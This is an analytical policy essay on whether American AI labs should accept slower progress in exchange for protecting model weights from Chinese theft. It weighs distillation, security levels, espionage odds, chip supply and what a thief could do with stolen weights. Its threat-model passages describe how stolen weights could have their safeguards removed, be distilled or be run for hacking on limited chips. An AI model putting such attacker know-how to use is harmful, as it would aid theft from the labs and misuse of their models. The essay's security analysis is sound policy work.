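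The incidents also took up staff. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic is moving 150 product engineers to jobs focused primarily on security. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk by a former Anthropic employee, put the company's entire security team at a few dozen people in February 2024, up from two part-timers, and said it would soon double. Because the 150 come from product work, Anthropic's customers may notice their absence sooner than the researchers training its next model do.

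### Whether Chinese labs would keep their pace

A lab that slows down alone loses ground first to its American competitors. Nevo gives this as a reason labs invest too little in security, because a lab that spends heavily falls behind if the others do not follow. Aschenbrenner agrees in Situational Awareness that a 10% slowdown might hurt a single lab commercially, but thinks the country would be better off if every lab accepted it. A company that says security would let China win the race may be at least as worried about its American rivals. If all American labs slowed down equally, that worry would disappear and only the effect on competition with China would remain.

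Chinese developers have burdens of their own. Abiri points out that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. This is weak evidence against the second premise, because the rules apply to services offered to the public and do not stop a company from training better models in the meantime. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later passed the process within weeks. Chinese labs also have less to guard. A company that publishes its weights has no reason to spend money protecting them, and Dean expects Chinese labs to keep few secrets while they are behind.

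Copying is a better reason to doubt the premise. A Chinese lab that trains on the answers of American models, or repeats methods American labs have shown to work, needs American progress to make its own. If the next American model comes out three months late, the lab must wait three months longer to copy it. Both countries would slow down, and the American lead, measured in months, would stay about the same.

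In practice Chinese labs do both. Suppose their own work would let them advance at half the American pace, copying supplies the other half, and the progress they get from copying is proportional to how far behind they are. Suppose also that their lag has settled at seven months. If American labs then slow down permanently by 10%, they make 0.9 months of progress per month, measured at their old pace. The Chinese labs' own work still supplies 0.5, so they need only 0.4 from copying to keep up. Copying falls to that level when the gap has shrunk by a fifth, to what American labs used to achieve in 5.6 months. That much progress now takes American labs 6.2 months, so the lead settles there.

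Under these assumptions, the slowdown shortens America's lead by 0.8 months, and the loss then stops growing. If Chinese labs copied nothing and matched the pace American labs kept before the slowdown, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months each year. If they depended entirely on copying, the slowdown would not shorten the lead in the long run.

A sudden pause works differently at first. The American lead shrinks almost day for day, because Chinese labs can keep learning from American models already on the market, which are months ahead of their own. After the pause, the lead grows back to the extent that Chinese labs depend on copying.

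It is uncertain how much Chinese labs depend on copying American ones. IFP estimates that distillation halves the lead America's chips would otherwise give it, which suggests that copying plays a large role. Dean likewise describes DeepSeek as a fast follower. But Abiri credits DeepSeek with real advances in efficiency that the chip shortage forced it to make. The second premise is therefore probably partly true, in that Chinese labs would slow down along with American ones, but by less.

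### Whether a few months decide who leads

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, mainly disputes the third premise. He calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, which he thinks it does not. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in about a year. Abiri therefore sees no reason for a country to give up permanent protections for an advantage that disappears within months.

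His figures exaggerate how far China had caught up because they come from public tests, which understate the gap. The best estimate of the gap for 2026 is still six to eight months. The fact that rivals soon match each American model also does not show that America will soon lose its lead, because they could match every model seven months after its release and still be seven months behind.

Abiri's explanation for the short lead also makes his article harder to use as an argument against security. He attributes the short lead to cheaper training, open publication, leaks and the movement of researchers between employers. He cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its AI development, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in the same year. If American advantages fade partly because labs fail to protect them, better protection would make them last longer. His article is therefore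 a stronger argument against scrapping safety rules than against guarding models.

The best reply to Abiri is that a lead of a few months may soon matter much more than it has so far. Dean argues that a lead in models that speed up AI research can compound, because each model helps its owner build the next one sooner. Aschenbrenner claims in Situational Awareness that a lead of even months in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could bring a decisive military advantage. Abiri's evidence cannot rule out either possibility, because it comes from a period in which people did nearly all the research. But Dean and Aschenbrenner are forecasting, and neither can point to a case in which a lead of a few months has decided anything.

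Aschenbrenner accepts that a lead of a few months could be decisive but still rejects the slowdown argument. He argues that American labs would be better off working at 90% of their speed and keeping their secrets than working at full speed and having everything stolen. Theft could erase the whole lead at once, and the more those months matter, the greater that loss would be.

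## The argument that theft would forfeit the lead

Aschenbrenner's choice between 90% speed and total loss depends on several assumptions. American labs must have something worth stealing, and China must want it and be able to steal it despite the labs' current defences. The theft must give China most of the American lead, and stricter security must be able to prevent or at least delay it. If any of these assumptions is false, strict security slows American labs and protects little.

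The value to a thief of what the labs hold depends on when the theft happens. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that securing weights did not yet matter much in 2024, because GPT-4 would have done little for China without the methods behind it. He most feared the theft of a future model able to do AI research by itself, just as American labs were about to use it to build its successors. He argued that China could then do the same, even from far behind, and any American lead "would vanish". How much a thief would gain from a less capable model is harder to say, and depends largely on whether the thief has the chips to run it.

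### From an essay to letters from Congress

Some people accepted that secrets would leak but expected America to stay ahead by moving faster. Aschenbrenner replied that China might build data centers faster and take fewer precautions, so matching America's models could be enough for it to win. Even if America stayed ahead, he argued, a lead of one or two months would leave no time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two years might leave enough. He added that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the same models. That danger would remain even if China were not competing. The rest of his answer assumes that superintelligence will arrive soon.

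Others soon made the case without that assumption. In 2025 Covino and Delaney wrote *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They cited estimates that China was 7 to 10 months behind, and argued that investment and export controls could preserve or widen the gap, but only if America protected its breakthroughs from theft and sabotage. They thought the main danger was the theft of models that labs use internally and have not released, and that the companies could not protect these models without government help.

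By May 2025, the House Judiciary Committee was already studying ways to stop the theft of AI data, including model weights, according to The Washington Times (2025). Representative Darrell Issa cited DeepSeek as an example. Another House committee had accused DeepSeek's staff of infiltrating American models and breaking their owners' terms of service, a charge the Chinese embassy called "groundless". Neither accusation involves taking a file of weights. Distillation shows only that Chinese companies are willing to take what they can reach through ordinary access, but politicians still often cite it as proof that China steals AI.

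Arnold (2025), a political scientist, responded to opponents of regulation in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an August article for the national security site War on the Rocks. The opponents held that labs already had good reasons to behave responsibly, and that export controls would slow China while America innovated. Arnold replied that a commercial company cannot defend itself against a determined state, whatever its incentives, and compared the labs to privately owned nuclear facilities. His plan would leave low-risk models unregulated but require developers of high-risk ones to use government-audited data centers, submit staff to federal vetting and follow rules that treat models as state secrets.

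Arnold also wanted the government to share the expense, so that labs would see security as a joint investment rather than a burden. This answers only part of the slowdown argument, because federal money can pay for a secure building but does not shorten the time researchers wait for permission to run experiments.

In April 2026 Lohn presented a version of the argument based on public spending to the commission on China. The labs benefit from public help with energy, financing and regulation, and they complain that China is freeloading on American investment. Lohn said that before Congress gives developers that help, it should demand assurances that they can protect their technology. His argument assumes only that taxpayers would object to paying for China's progress, so it does not depend on superintelligence or even a close race.

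At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July, former officials stressed the government's own role in protecting AI. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat. The White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but it has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI comparable to the one it ordered for quantum research.

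Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, warned that China could wipe out America's lead in one click by stealing an advanced model's weights. On 30 September he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper in French translation, he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their models' weights, and for details of their defences.

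President Trump had announced the day before that technology executives had agreed to voluntary standards. He has repeatedly played down worries about AI by saying that America must keep its edge over China, which Khanna says weak security could forfeit. The companies had not answered Khanna when Reuters published its story, and none appears to have published a reply by late November. Their answers would matter because outsiders do not know how often anyone has tried to steal weights or how close the attempts came to succeeding.

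### China's reasons to steal, and its reasons not to

Lohn describes Chinese incentives to steal American AI as "mixed". In his view the Communist Party, which already keeps American AI services out, may fear relying on foreign technology that could be cut off in a crisis. It also knows that a model can carry its designers' political views or hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. In spring 2026 a leak of Anthropic's code showed that the company had a routine for corrupting models built to copy its product, so a Chinese agency might reasonably wonder what else an American lab had built in.

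These worries apply most to offering a stolen model to the public. They matter less to an intelligence service that wants to study the model on an isolated machine or use it for hacking. A thief who holds the weights also does not have to fear that the US government will cut off access.

Lohn says that China had limited motives for stealing AI until recently. It now has stronger ones because the best models are useful for hacking. The companies that run these models also hold lists of thousands of software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so a break-in could yield more than the model. A further motive is that China cannot buy access to models such as Mythos.

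Withholding a dangerous model therefore raises the reward for stealing its weights, even as it keeps the model from criminals and from companies that would copy its answers. Tighter measures against distillation could have the same effect, since a Chinese lab that can no longer learn from a model's answers has more to gain from the model itself. A lab that restricts access without improving its protection against theft may make theft more attractive, even though it is harder than distillation.

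China's commercial strategy gives it less reason to attempt a state break-in at an American lab. The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) concluded that Chinese developers publish their weights as part of a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on their models, and that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A company that wants its model widely used needs it to be cheap and good enough, and it can pursue that with much less risk than a state break-in would involve. It could hardly publish a stolen American model under its own name without the American lab recognising it.

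At the July hearing Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that frontier labs are where China's Ministry of State Security would be looking today. He inferred this from what such a service would want and was not reporting an operation. The inference is strongest for a model that can hack or do research and that China cannot use without stealing it, and much weaker for a general-purpose model that anyone can use for a monthly fee.

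### How hard a theft would be

China has the means to attempt a theft many times a year. A lab needs security level 4 (SL4) on RAND's scale to withstand China's routine state operations, and Thiergart guessed in 2025 that most frontier labs were only finishing SL2. In an April 2025 forecast, Dean expected the leading American companies to reach SL3 against weight theft by the end of 2026, and thought Google might already be there. Even on his schedule, the labs would now be one level short of SL4.

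These are estimates by people without access to the labs' defences or to Chinese plans. The history of Chinese espionage supports them to some extent. American officials have concluded several times that China stole sensitive military data, including aircraft data. Lohn also cites a 2009 campaign that took intellectual property from large American technology companies, and says that hopes of Chinese restraint after a 2015 understanding between the two presidents have faded. These cases show that Chinese services have been able and willing to steal from large, well-funded organisations, but not how often such operations fail.

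Dean also drew on two anonymous polls at AI security workshops, the first in Berkeley in November 2024 and the second online in January 2025.

| Statement | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 27 | 78% agreed, 7% disagreed |
| No company will achieve SL5 for its weights without government help and a legal requirement or strong incentive | 27 | 63% agreed, 19% disagreed |
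| With top priority and over $100 billion, the government could bring a whole AI project to SL5 in under six months | 27 | 22% agreed, 56% disagreed |
| If a state steals US weights in 2027, the US government will find out within a month | About 10 | 46.9% probability |
| A US government project's 200 top researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, despite screening | About 10 | 51% probability |
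| A data center on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate will meet SL5 before 2028 | About 10 | 41.5% probability |

The 78% is the share of people who agreed, not their estimate of the chance of theft. The statement would also be true if any state stole any frontier model, even one that American labs had surpassed by the time anyone could use it. Security specialists who attend a workshop on protecting AI probably worry about theft more than their colleagues do. The polls are therefore good evidence that such specialists consider the labs vulnerable, but weak evidence of when a theft will happen or how much damage it will do.

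Dean's forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of one possible future in which China trails by about six months until it steals the most advanced American model in early 2027. The American lab is then at the third security level. The US government learns of the theft within a month, a little faster than the polls implied, and helps the lab reach the fourth level during the summer and the fifth by the end of the year. Dean did not calculate the date of the theft from the polls. As of November 2026, the theft is still a prediction, though China's lag has so far matched his assumption.

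His figures for spies rest on less evidence. He assumes that about 0.5% of staff with access to a lab's most important secrets worked for the other side in 2024, a rate he takes from the Manhattan Project, and that this rises to 1% in 2026, or 20 people out of 2,000. At 0.5%, a group of 200 would have a 63% chance of including at least one spy if each member were equally likely to be one. This is close to the poll's 51%, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because the poll was also a guess and the Manhattan Project was a single wartime case.

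### No confirmed case

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, but Meta had already shared it with outside researchers. The best-known losses from the labs themselves, the Linwei Ding case at Google and the 2023 breach at OpenAI, involved research information. Alper wrote in her report on Khanna's letters that few cases of weight theft were known, but she named none.

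The closest case since then involves Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported two break-ins within a month. Investigators blamed the first on a well-known criminal group that wanted money. Greig described the AI material reached in the second only as datasets and "other AI-related data", but Inc. Russia, citing the company's statement of 9 November, also listed model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, added that the first breach had exposed partly built models in some cases.

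None of these accounts identifies the owner of the weights or connects the break-ins with China. Fireworks specialises in open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so the files most valuable to a thief were probably versions that customers had adapted. The case shows that weights can be exposed at a supplier, which matters to any lab that keeps copies on another company's machines, but it does not show that anyone can steal from a frontier lab.

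The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a spy who copies a file leaves the original in place and has good reason to stay quiet. Suppose each theft has a 47% chance of becoming public, a figure borrowed from Dean's second poll. A single theft would then remain hidden 53% of the time. Three separate thefts would all remain hidden 15% of the time, and five only 4%. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore evidence against frequent theft, but little evidence against a single one.

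The chance of exposure could be higher than 47%, because the poll asked about discovery within a month and investigators sometimes uncover a theft years later. It could also be lower, because the poll asked only whether the government would find out, and the government and the company might both not want to tell the public.

Some people believe China already has the weights. Arnold cites an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, an American firm, as evidence that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to the labs' most important property, including weights. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed China was downloading all American AI research and code every night.

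Chinese labs are unlikely to have a steady supply of current American weights. Their best released models are still six to eight months behind, and American companies accuse them of going to great trouble to collect answers from American models. A company that held the weights could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, without using fake accounts or risking losing access. An intelligence service could still have stolen a model and kept it for its own use, which would not change how Chinese companies behave.

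In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and the public cannot check whether he was right. Khanna's request for data on failed attempts could help, because a lab can count the attempts it stops. A large number from Chinese state groups would confirm the motive, but even a full count would leave out any theft that nobody noticed.

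### Whether security can prevent a theft or only delay it

No protection that a lab could install today would reliably stop a top-priority Chinese operation. The standard for SL5, the security level meant to stop such attackers, is still a draft. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security specialist who thought that if stealing the weights were China's first priority, it would probably succeed even against an all-out private security effort. The specialist thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%.

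Under Dean's definition, a lab reaches a given security level for its weights if it has a 95% chance of preventing attackers of the matching grade from stealing them within two months. If the attackers tried every two months, with the same 5% chance of success each time, the lab would have a 74% chance of avoiding theft for one year and a 54% chance for two. A lab with only a 50% chance of stopping each attempt would have less than a 2% chance of avoiding theft for a year.

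Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and defenders repair the weaknesses they discover. The true figures could therefore be higher or lower. But the calculation shows why a lab can meet this standard and still expect to lose its weights eventually, and why the better protection is worth having anyway.

If a lab reaches SL4, China's routine operations against it should mostly fail. Beijing would then have to use one of its few OC5 operations to steal the weights, and it might prefer to use that operation on a military or diplomatic target.

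Delaying a theft has value partly because an older model would advance China less. If China is seven months behind, stealing a model on the day it is finished could bring China forward by up to seven months. Stealing the same model four months later could bring it forward by only three, because Chinese labs would have matched the model by then anyway. A few months of protection can therefore preserve much of what a model contributes to the lead.

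Delaying a theft does not make it less harmful if the thief can always take the newest model. An intruder who gets in a year later takes that year's best model and gains as much as an earlier intruder would have gained from the best model at the time, although the delay does give America another year with its lead intact. Labs therefore need to detect and remove intruders as well as keep them out for as long as possible. After a single theft, a lab can rebuild its lead by developing better models, unless the stolen one speeds up Chinese research enough to prevent this. An intruder who remains in the lab's systems will take those better models too.

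Detecting a theft is also useful when it is too late to stop it. A government that knows China has stolen a model can warn the owners of vulnerable software and stop planning around a lead that no longer exists. If the theft goes unnoticed, officials may allow a lab to slow down for safety because they believe it is still months ahead.

Aschenbrenner gives another reason to value delay. He thought in 2024 that Beijing had not yet grasped how important AI would become and was not yet trying its hardest to steal it. He concluded that American labs could start with imperfect security as long as they improved it faster than Chinese espionage intensified, defending first against ordinary industrial spying and later against the full resources of a state.

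This reply also exposes a tension in the argument, because the more important AI is to Beijing, the more damaging theft becomes and the less likely any available protection is to stop it. If Beijing cares little, SL4 may be enough, but theft is also less likely. Stricter security helps most when China wants the weights enough to use its ordinary state operations but has not made them one of its few top priorities. Lohn's account of mixed but growing incentives suggests that China was in this position in 2026.

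Labs need years to build secure data centers, but Arnold warns that models improve within months. If a lab finishes a model that can automate AI research before it can protect that model, Aschenbrenner expects it to face two bad options. It can press ahead and probably let China get the model, or it can wait until its defenses are ready and risk losing the lead they are meant to protect.

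## How much stolen weights would help Chinese developers who are short of chips

A Chinese developer that steals a model skips the most expensive step in building one, but it still needs chips to use the model, and American export controls limit how many it can get. Depending on how the developer would use the model, these controls can help protect the labs, because a country that can't run a model widely gains little from stealing it, or make theft more attractive, because a country short of chips has the most trouble training such a model itself.

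### What a thief gains and still lacks

A Chinese lab that stole a model's weights would not need to repeat the training run. For a small fraction of that run's cost, it could remove the model's safeguards or train it further on military documents. It could also use the model's answers to train its own models.

Besides more chips, a Chinese developer that stole a model's weights would need software to run the model efficiently on the chips it has. The American lab will have written its own software for Nvidia's or Google's hardware. The developer also wouldn't get the training data, methods or record of failed experiments behind the weights, so it may have a model it could not have built and cannot improve much.

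### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an American lab used 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters. Active parameters are the weights used to produce each token, which in many large models are only some of the total. Each one needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so producing a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations.

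The theft saves as much computation as the model would need to produce 2.5 quadrillion tokens, which is the total training computation divided by the computation needed per token. At its recent rate of use on OpenRouter, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash would take more than two years to process that many.

Stolen weights save more time for a lab with fewer chips. Analysts measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a numerical precision common in training. If the chips average 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s need 145 days to finish the training run, and a million need about two weeks. The theft therefore saves a lab with 100,000 H100s ten times as many days as it saves a lab with a million.

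A developer that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, so a shortage limits how much work it can get from the model. Assume that an H100 achieves only 10% of its top speed when running the model, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and that each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second. Each chip can then run about ten copies. An owner with a million chips for inference could run about ten million copies, while a thief with 100,000 chips could run about one million equally capable copies and get a tenth as much work from them.

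Some uses need very little of this capacity. Generating a trillion tokens of training data for another model would take only 0.04% of the compute used to train the stolen model. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s could generate the data in under three days. The thief could use it to improve a model with 10 billion active parameters, and could run ten times as many copies of that model as of the stolen one on the same chips. The smaller model would be less capable, but a thief with a tenth of the chips could sometimes get more than a tenth of the benefit.

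### How much computing power China has

Anthropic's May essay cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures match the most generous scenario for Huawei in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. That scenario assumes the company will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's median scenario assumes half as many chips and puts Huawei at under 3% of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 1% by 2027.

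Epoch AI reached a similar result in September by estimating how much memory Huawei could obtain. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips would contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The others would use slower memory, smuggled parts or a foreign stockpile that Epoch expects to run out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

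A Chinese developer that stole weights could use more chips than Huawei makes in a year, because China also imports, smuggles and rents chips. Legal imports are the hardest to predict. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip released in 2024, case by case. TIME cited reports that Chinese customs officials initially blocked the chips. Beijing later approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach China's leading AI firms. IFP puts reported orders at over two million chips as of January, which is about as much compute as one lab the size of OpenAI has.

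Despite the orders and approvals, H200 exports had probably added little to China's compute by the spring. Lohn testified in April that China had bought none of the newly cleared chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of the Chinese market was zero. None of these accounts documents a large delivery since.

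Large deliveries of American chips would reduce China's compute shortage. IFP estimates that America would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China without exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales, depending mainly on Chinese demand. According to McGuire, three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

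Smuggling has already added a lot to China's chip supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around two million. An earlier study by the think tank CNAS (2025) attributed much less of China's supply to smuggling, with middle estimates of 6% of the inference capacity and 10% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024.

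Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in May that this was legal, and that rented chips are more than good enough for training frontier models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work. ByteDance reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, according to the House Select Committee. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. The US has since tightened its rules on these rentals, so the total may have fallen.

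A company using stolen weights on rented machines abroad would also take a risk it avoids at home. Someone else operates the data center, and an American supplier or a foreign government could cut off access or seize the equipment. Rented chips are therefore more useful for freeing up a lab's own machines than for running the stolen model.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that without a credible total for China's compute, judgements about export controls rest on hunches. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cited IFP's figures for national production in testimony in June. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts America's total compute at five times China's, while RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts it at ten times. The table shows how much the ratio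 depends on what the analysts count.

| What the estimate compares | Source | American compute per unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | McGuire, generous scenario | 25 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | Epoch AI | About 25 |
| American and Huawei's output in 2026 | IFP, cited by Feith | 43 to 111 |
| Compute produced in 2026, with unrestricted H200 sales | IFP | 1.2 to 6.7 |
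| AI compute located in each country, since 2022 | Epoch AI | 7 |
| Total compute | AI Futures Project | 5 |
| Total compute in 2025 | RAND | About 10 |
| Total compute if America tightens its controls | Study cited by Anthropic | About 11 |

A thief can use every chip within its reach, including old ones, so total compute is the relevant measure. Estimates suggest that America now has five to ten times as much as China. The ratio of 25 to 1 describes one year's output from two companies, and Anthropic's 11 to 1 depends on a change in policy. If Huawei's production stays as far behind as Epoch expects and Washington limits China's other sources of chips, the ratio of total compute will rise.

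### Running an American model on Chinese chips

Huawei's chips are further behind in training than in running finished models. A chip running a model has to read the model's active weights from memory for each token it writes, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can do less than a sixth as many operations a second as Nvidia's B300, according to Epoch AI, but its memory is half as fast. Epoch assumes that the Huawei chip will also cost about half as much, so the two would offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei can't make many of these chips yet because they need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce.

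Training on Huawei chips has also gone badly. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, but could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. A lab that stole a model's weights would not have to train the model itself. Training on Chinese chips may be getting easier, though. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese technology company, to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. If Chinese labs can do this reliably, stolen weights will save them less.

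Some Chinese developers already routinely run models on domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips have begun to power inference for popular models. A LessWrong forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, estimates that Huawei's CloudMatrix, a system of 384 linked chips, is about half as cost-efficient as the systems available to American companies. A stolen American model would still need adapting to Chinese hardware. Epoch notes that changing the inference software can alter performance more than tenfold on the same hardware, so the model might run slowly until engineers had rewritten much of the code used to run it.

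Scattered chips are also less of a problem for a thief than for a lab training its own model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that domestic chips are spread across many developers and tend to have many defects, which makes large-scale training much harder. Training needs tens of thousands of chips to work together for months, whereas separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate. A two-terabyte weight file would only just fit in the memory of 16 Ascend 910C chips, so a few dozen chips in one building could run the model with some room for working data.

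CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of them for one lab to match its American rivals. CSIS thought that China could already assemble 100,000 chips for a training run, but that its patchwork of supplies would be inadequate once a single model needed millions. Stealing the weights would remove that limit, since the American lab would already have trained the model. China would still need large numbers of chips to put the model to wide use, but they would not have to be in one place.

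Some of those chips may be idle. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips were unused, though it adds that many of the data centers seemed too unstable to serve models at scale. The figure is weak evidence about the leading labs, which complain of shortages. But an intelligence agency that needed a few thousand chips would probably find them easily.

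### Greenblatt's argument that chips would decide

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 led some people to conclude that China was catching up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (2025) that the quality of China's own models mattered less than they thought, because if powerful AI arrived soon, American labs would have inadequate security and China would probably steal their models anyway.

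He expects theft to become harder as AI improves. AI that makes the labour in AI research ten times faster might have SL3 protection at most, so a state that wanted it could easily steal it. By the time AI outperforms the best human experts, labs might have reached SL4, but he thinks a theft would probably still succeed. He expects security to hold only once AI is far beyond human ability, partly because earlier AI systems will have helped to improve security.

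Both countries would then have much the same models during the period when AI replaces human experts. They would differ in how many chips they had, how quickly they could adapt a stolen model and how well they used it. Greenblatt thinks chips would matter most, because the AI itself could help with the other two. He concludes that export controls are particularly important and must cover chips for inference. Controls aimed only at preventing large training runs would not stop a country from running a model it had stolen.

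American policy has not consistently followed this logic. RAND points out that Nvidia's H20, a chip suited to running models, continued to reach China until 2025. The H200 would help a thief more. McGuire calculates that it has over six times the H20's processing power, and Huawei's roadmap shows no chip that beats it on both processing power and memory speed until late 2027. Someone who expects China to steal American models therefore has more reason to oppose H200 exports than someone who worries only about what China can train.

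But China also gets chips despite export controls, and not only by smuggling. RAND describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip components for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. These gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s, more than Epoch's middle estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Greenblatt's argument still holds because a leak of chips has limited effects. To double the number of copies of a model that China can run, smugglers have to deliver twice as many chips, whereas a single theft of the weights is enough for every copy. Imperfect chip controls therefore still reduce what China can do with a stolen model, while a lab may lose the whole model through a single security failure.

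His argument also depends on how soon such AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case for strict chip controls depends on superintelligence being near, and that AI progress has levelled off. The claim that progress has levelled off looks weak now, because Mythos Preview has since proved much better than earlier models at finding software flaws. The claim about superintelligence has more merit. If AI remains an ordinary commercial technology for a decade, a few stolen models will matter less, and strict controls will cost the United States chip sales.

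Greenblatt considers small improvements in security important even with chip controls, and he wants a high level of security before anyone builds superintelligence. He concedes that a more competitive Chinese industry makes security somewhat less appealing, because China would have less to gain from theft and could adapt stolen models sooner.

### How long a stolen model stays valuable

If China is seven months behind, stealing even a brand-new American model puts it at most seven months ahead of its own labs' work. That advantage shrinks every month as those labs catch up with the stolen model. If American labs prevent further thefts, their lead grows back at the same rate.

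Any delay in using the model uses up part of those seven months. A lab that needed two months to make the model run well on Huawei chips would have five months of advantage left. Chinese labs could extend the benefit by using the stolen model to train their own models, which would then improve sooner than planned. But this training can pass on only the abilities the stolen model already has, so its benefit also fades as frontier models improve.

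A model built for hacking may lose value faster, because defenders can use it too. Anthropic says Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Each fix removes a weakness that a stolen copy could have found. A thief would therefore gain more from a model that the lab has finished but not yet given to defenders than from one that software companies have used for months.

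Stolen weights would stay useful much longer if the model could speed up AI research, because the thief could use it to build successors. How far the thief got would then depend on its supply of chips. In a hypothetical case, AI lets American labs make three months of progress every month, measured at the old pace, while Chinese labs without such a model make one. If the Chinese labs started seven months behind, they would be 19 months behind after half a year.

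Suppose China steals the model at the start of that half-year but has only enough chips to make two months of progress every month. It would start level with the Americans and end six months behind. If it had fewer chips and made one and a half months of progress every month, it would end nine months behind. With as many chips as the Americans, it might stay level. In each case the theft closes the original gap, and China's chip supply determines how fast a new one opens.

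The two rates are guesses, and nobody has measured how much research a stolen model could do with a tenth of the owner's compute. Anthropic argues that better methods cannot make up for missing chips, because labs find those methods by running experiments that take a lot of compute. If that is right, a thief with few chips would quickly fall behind again. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but researchers do need chips to test ideas, whether a person or an AI model came up with them.

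### Hacking, mass service and research

**Hacking** needs the fewest chips. On the assumptions of the earlier example, 100 H100s could run 1,000 copies of the stolen model. Long tasks use more memory and might cut the number of copies per chip tenfold, in which case 1,000 copies would need 1,000 H100s. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, but the hacking operation could run on a little over 1% of Horinger's computing power.

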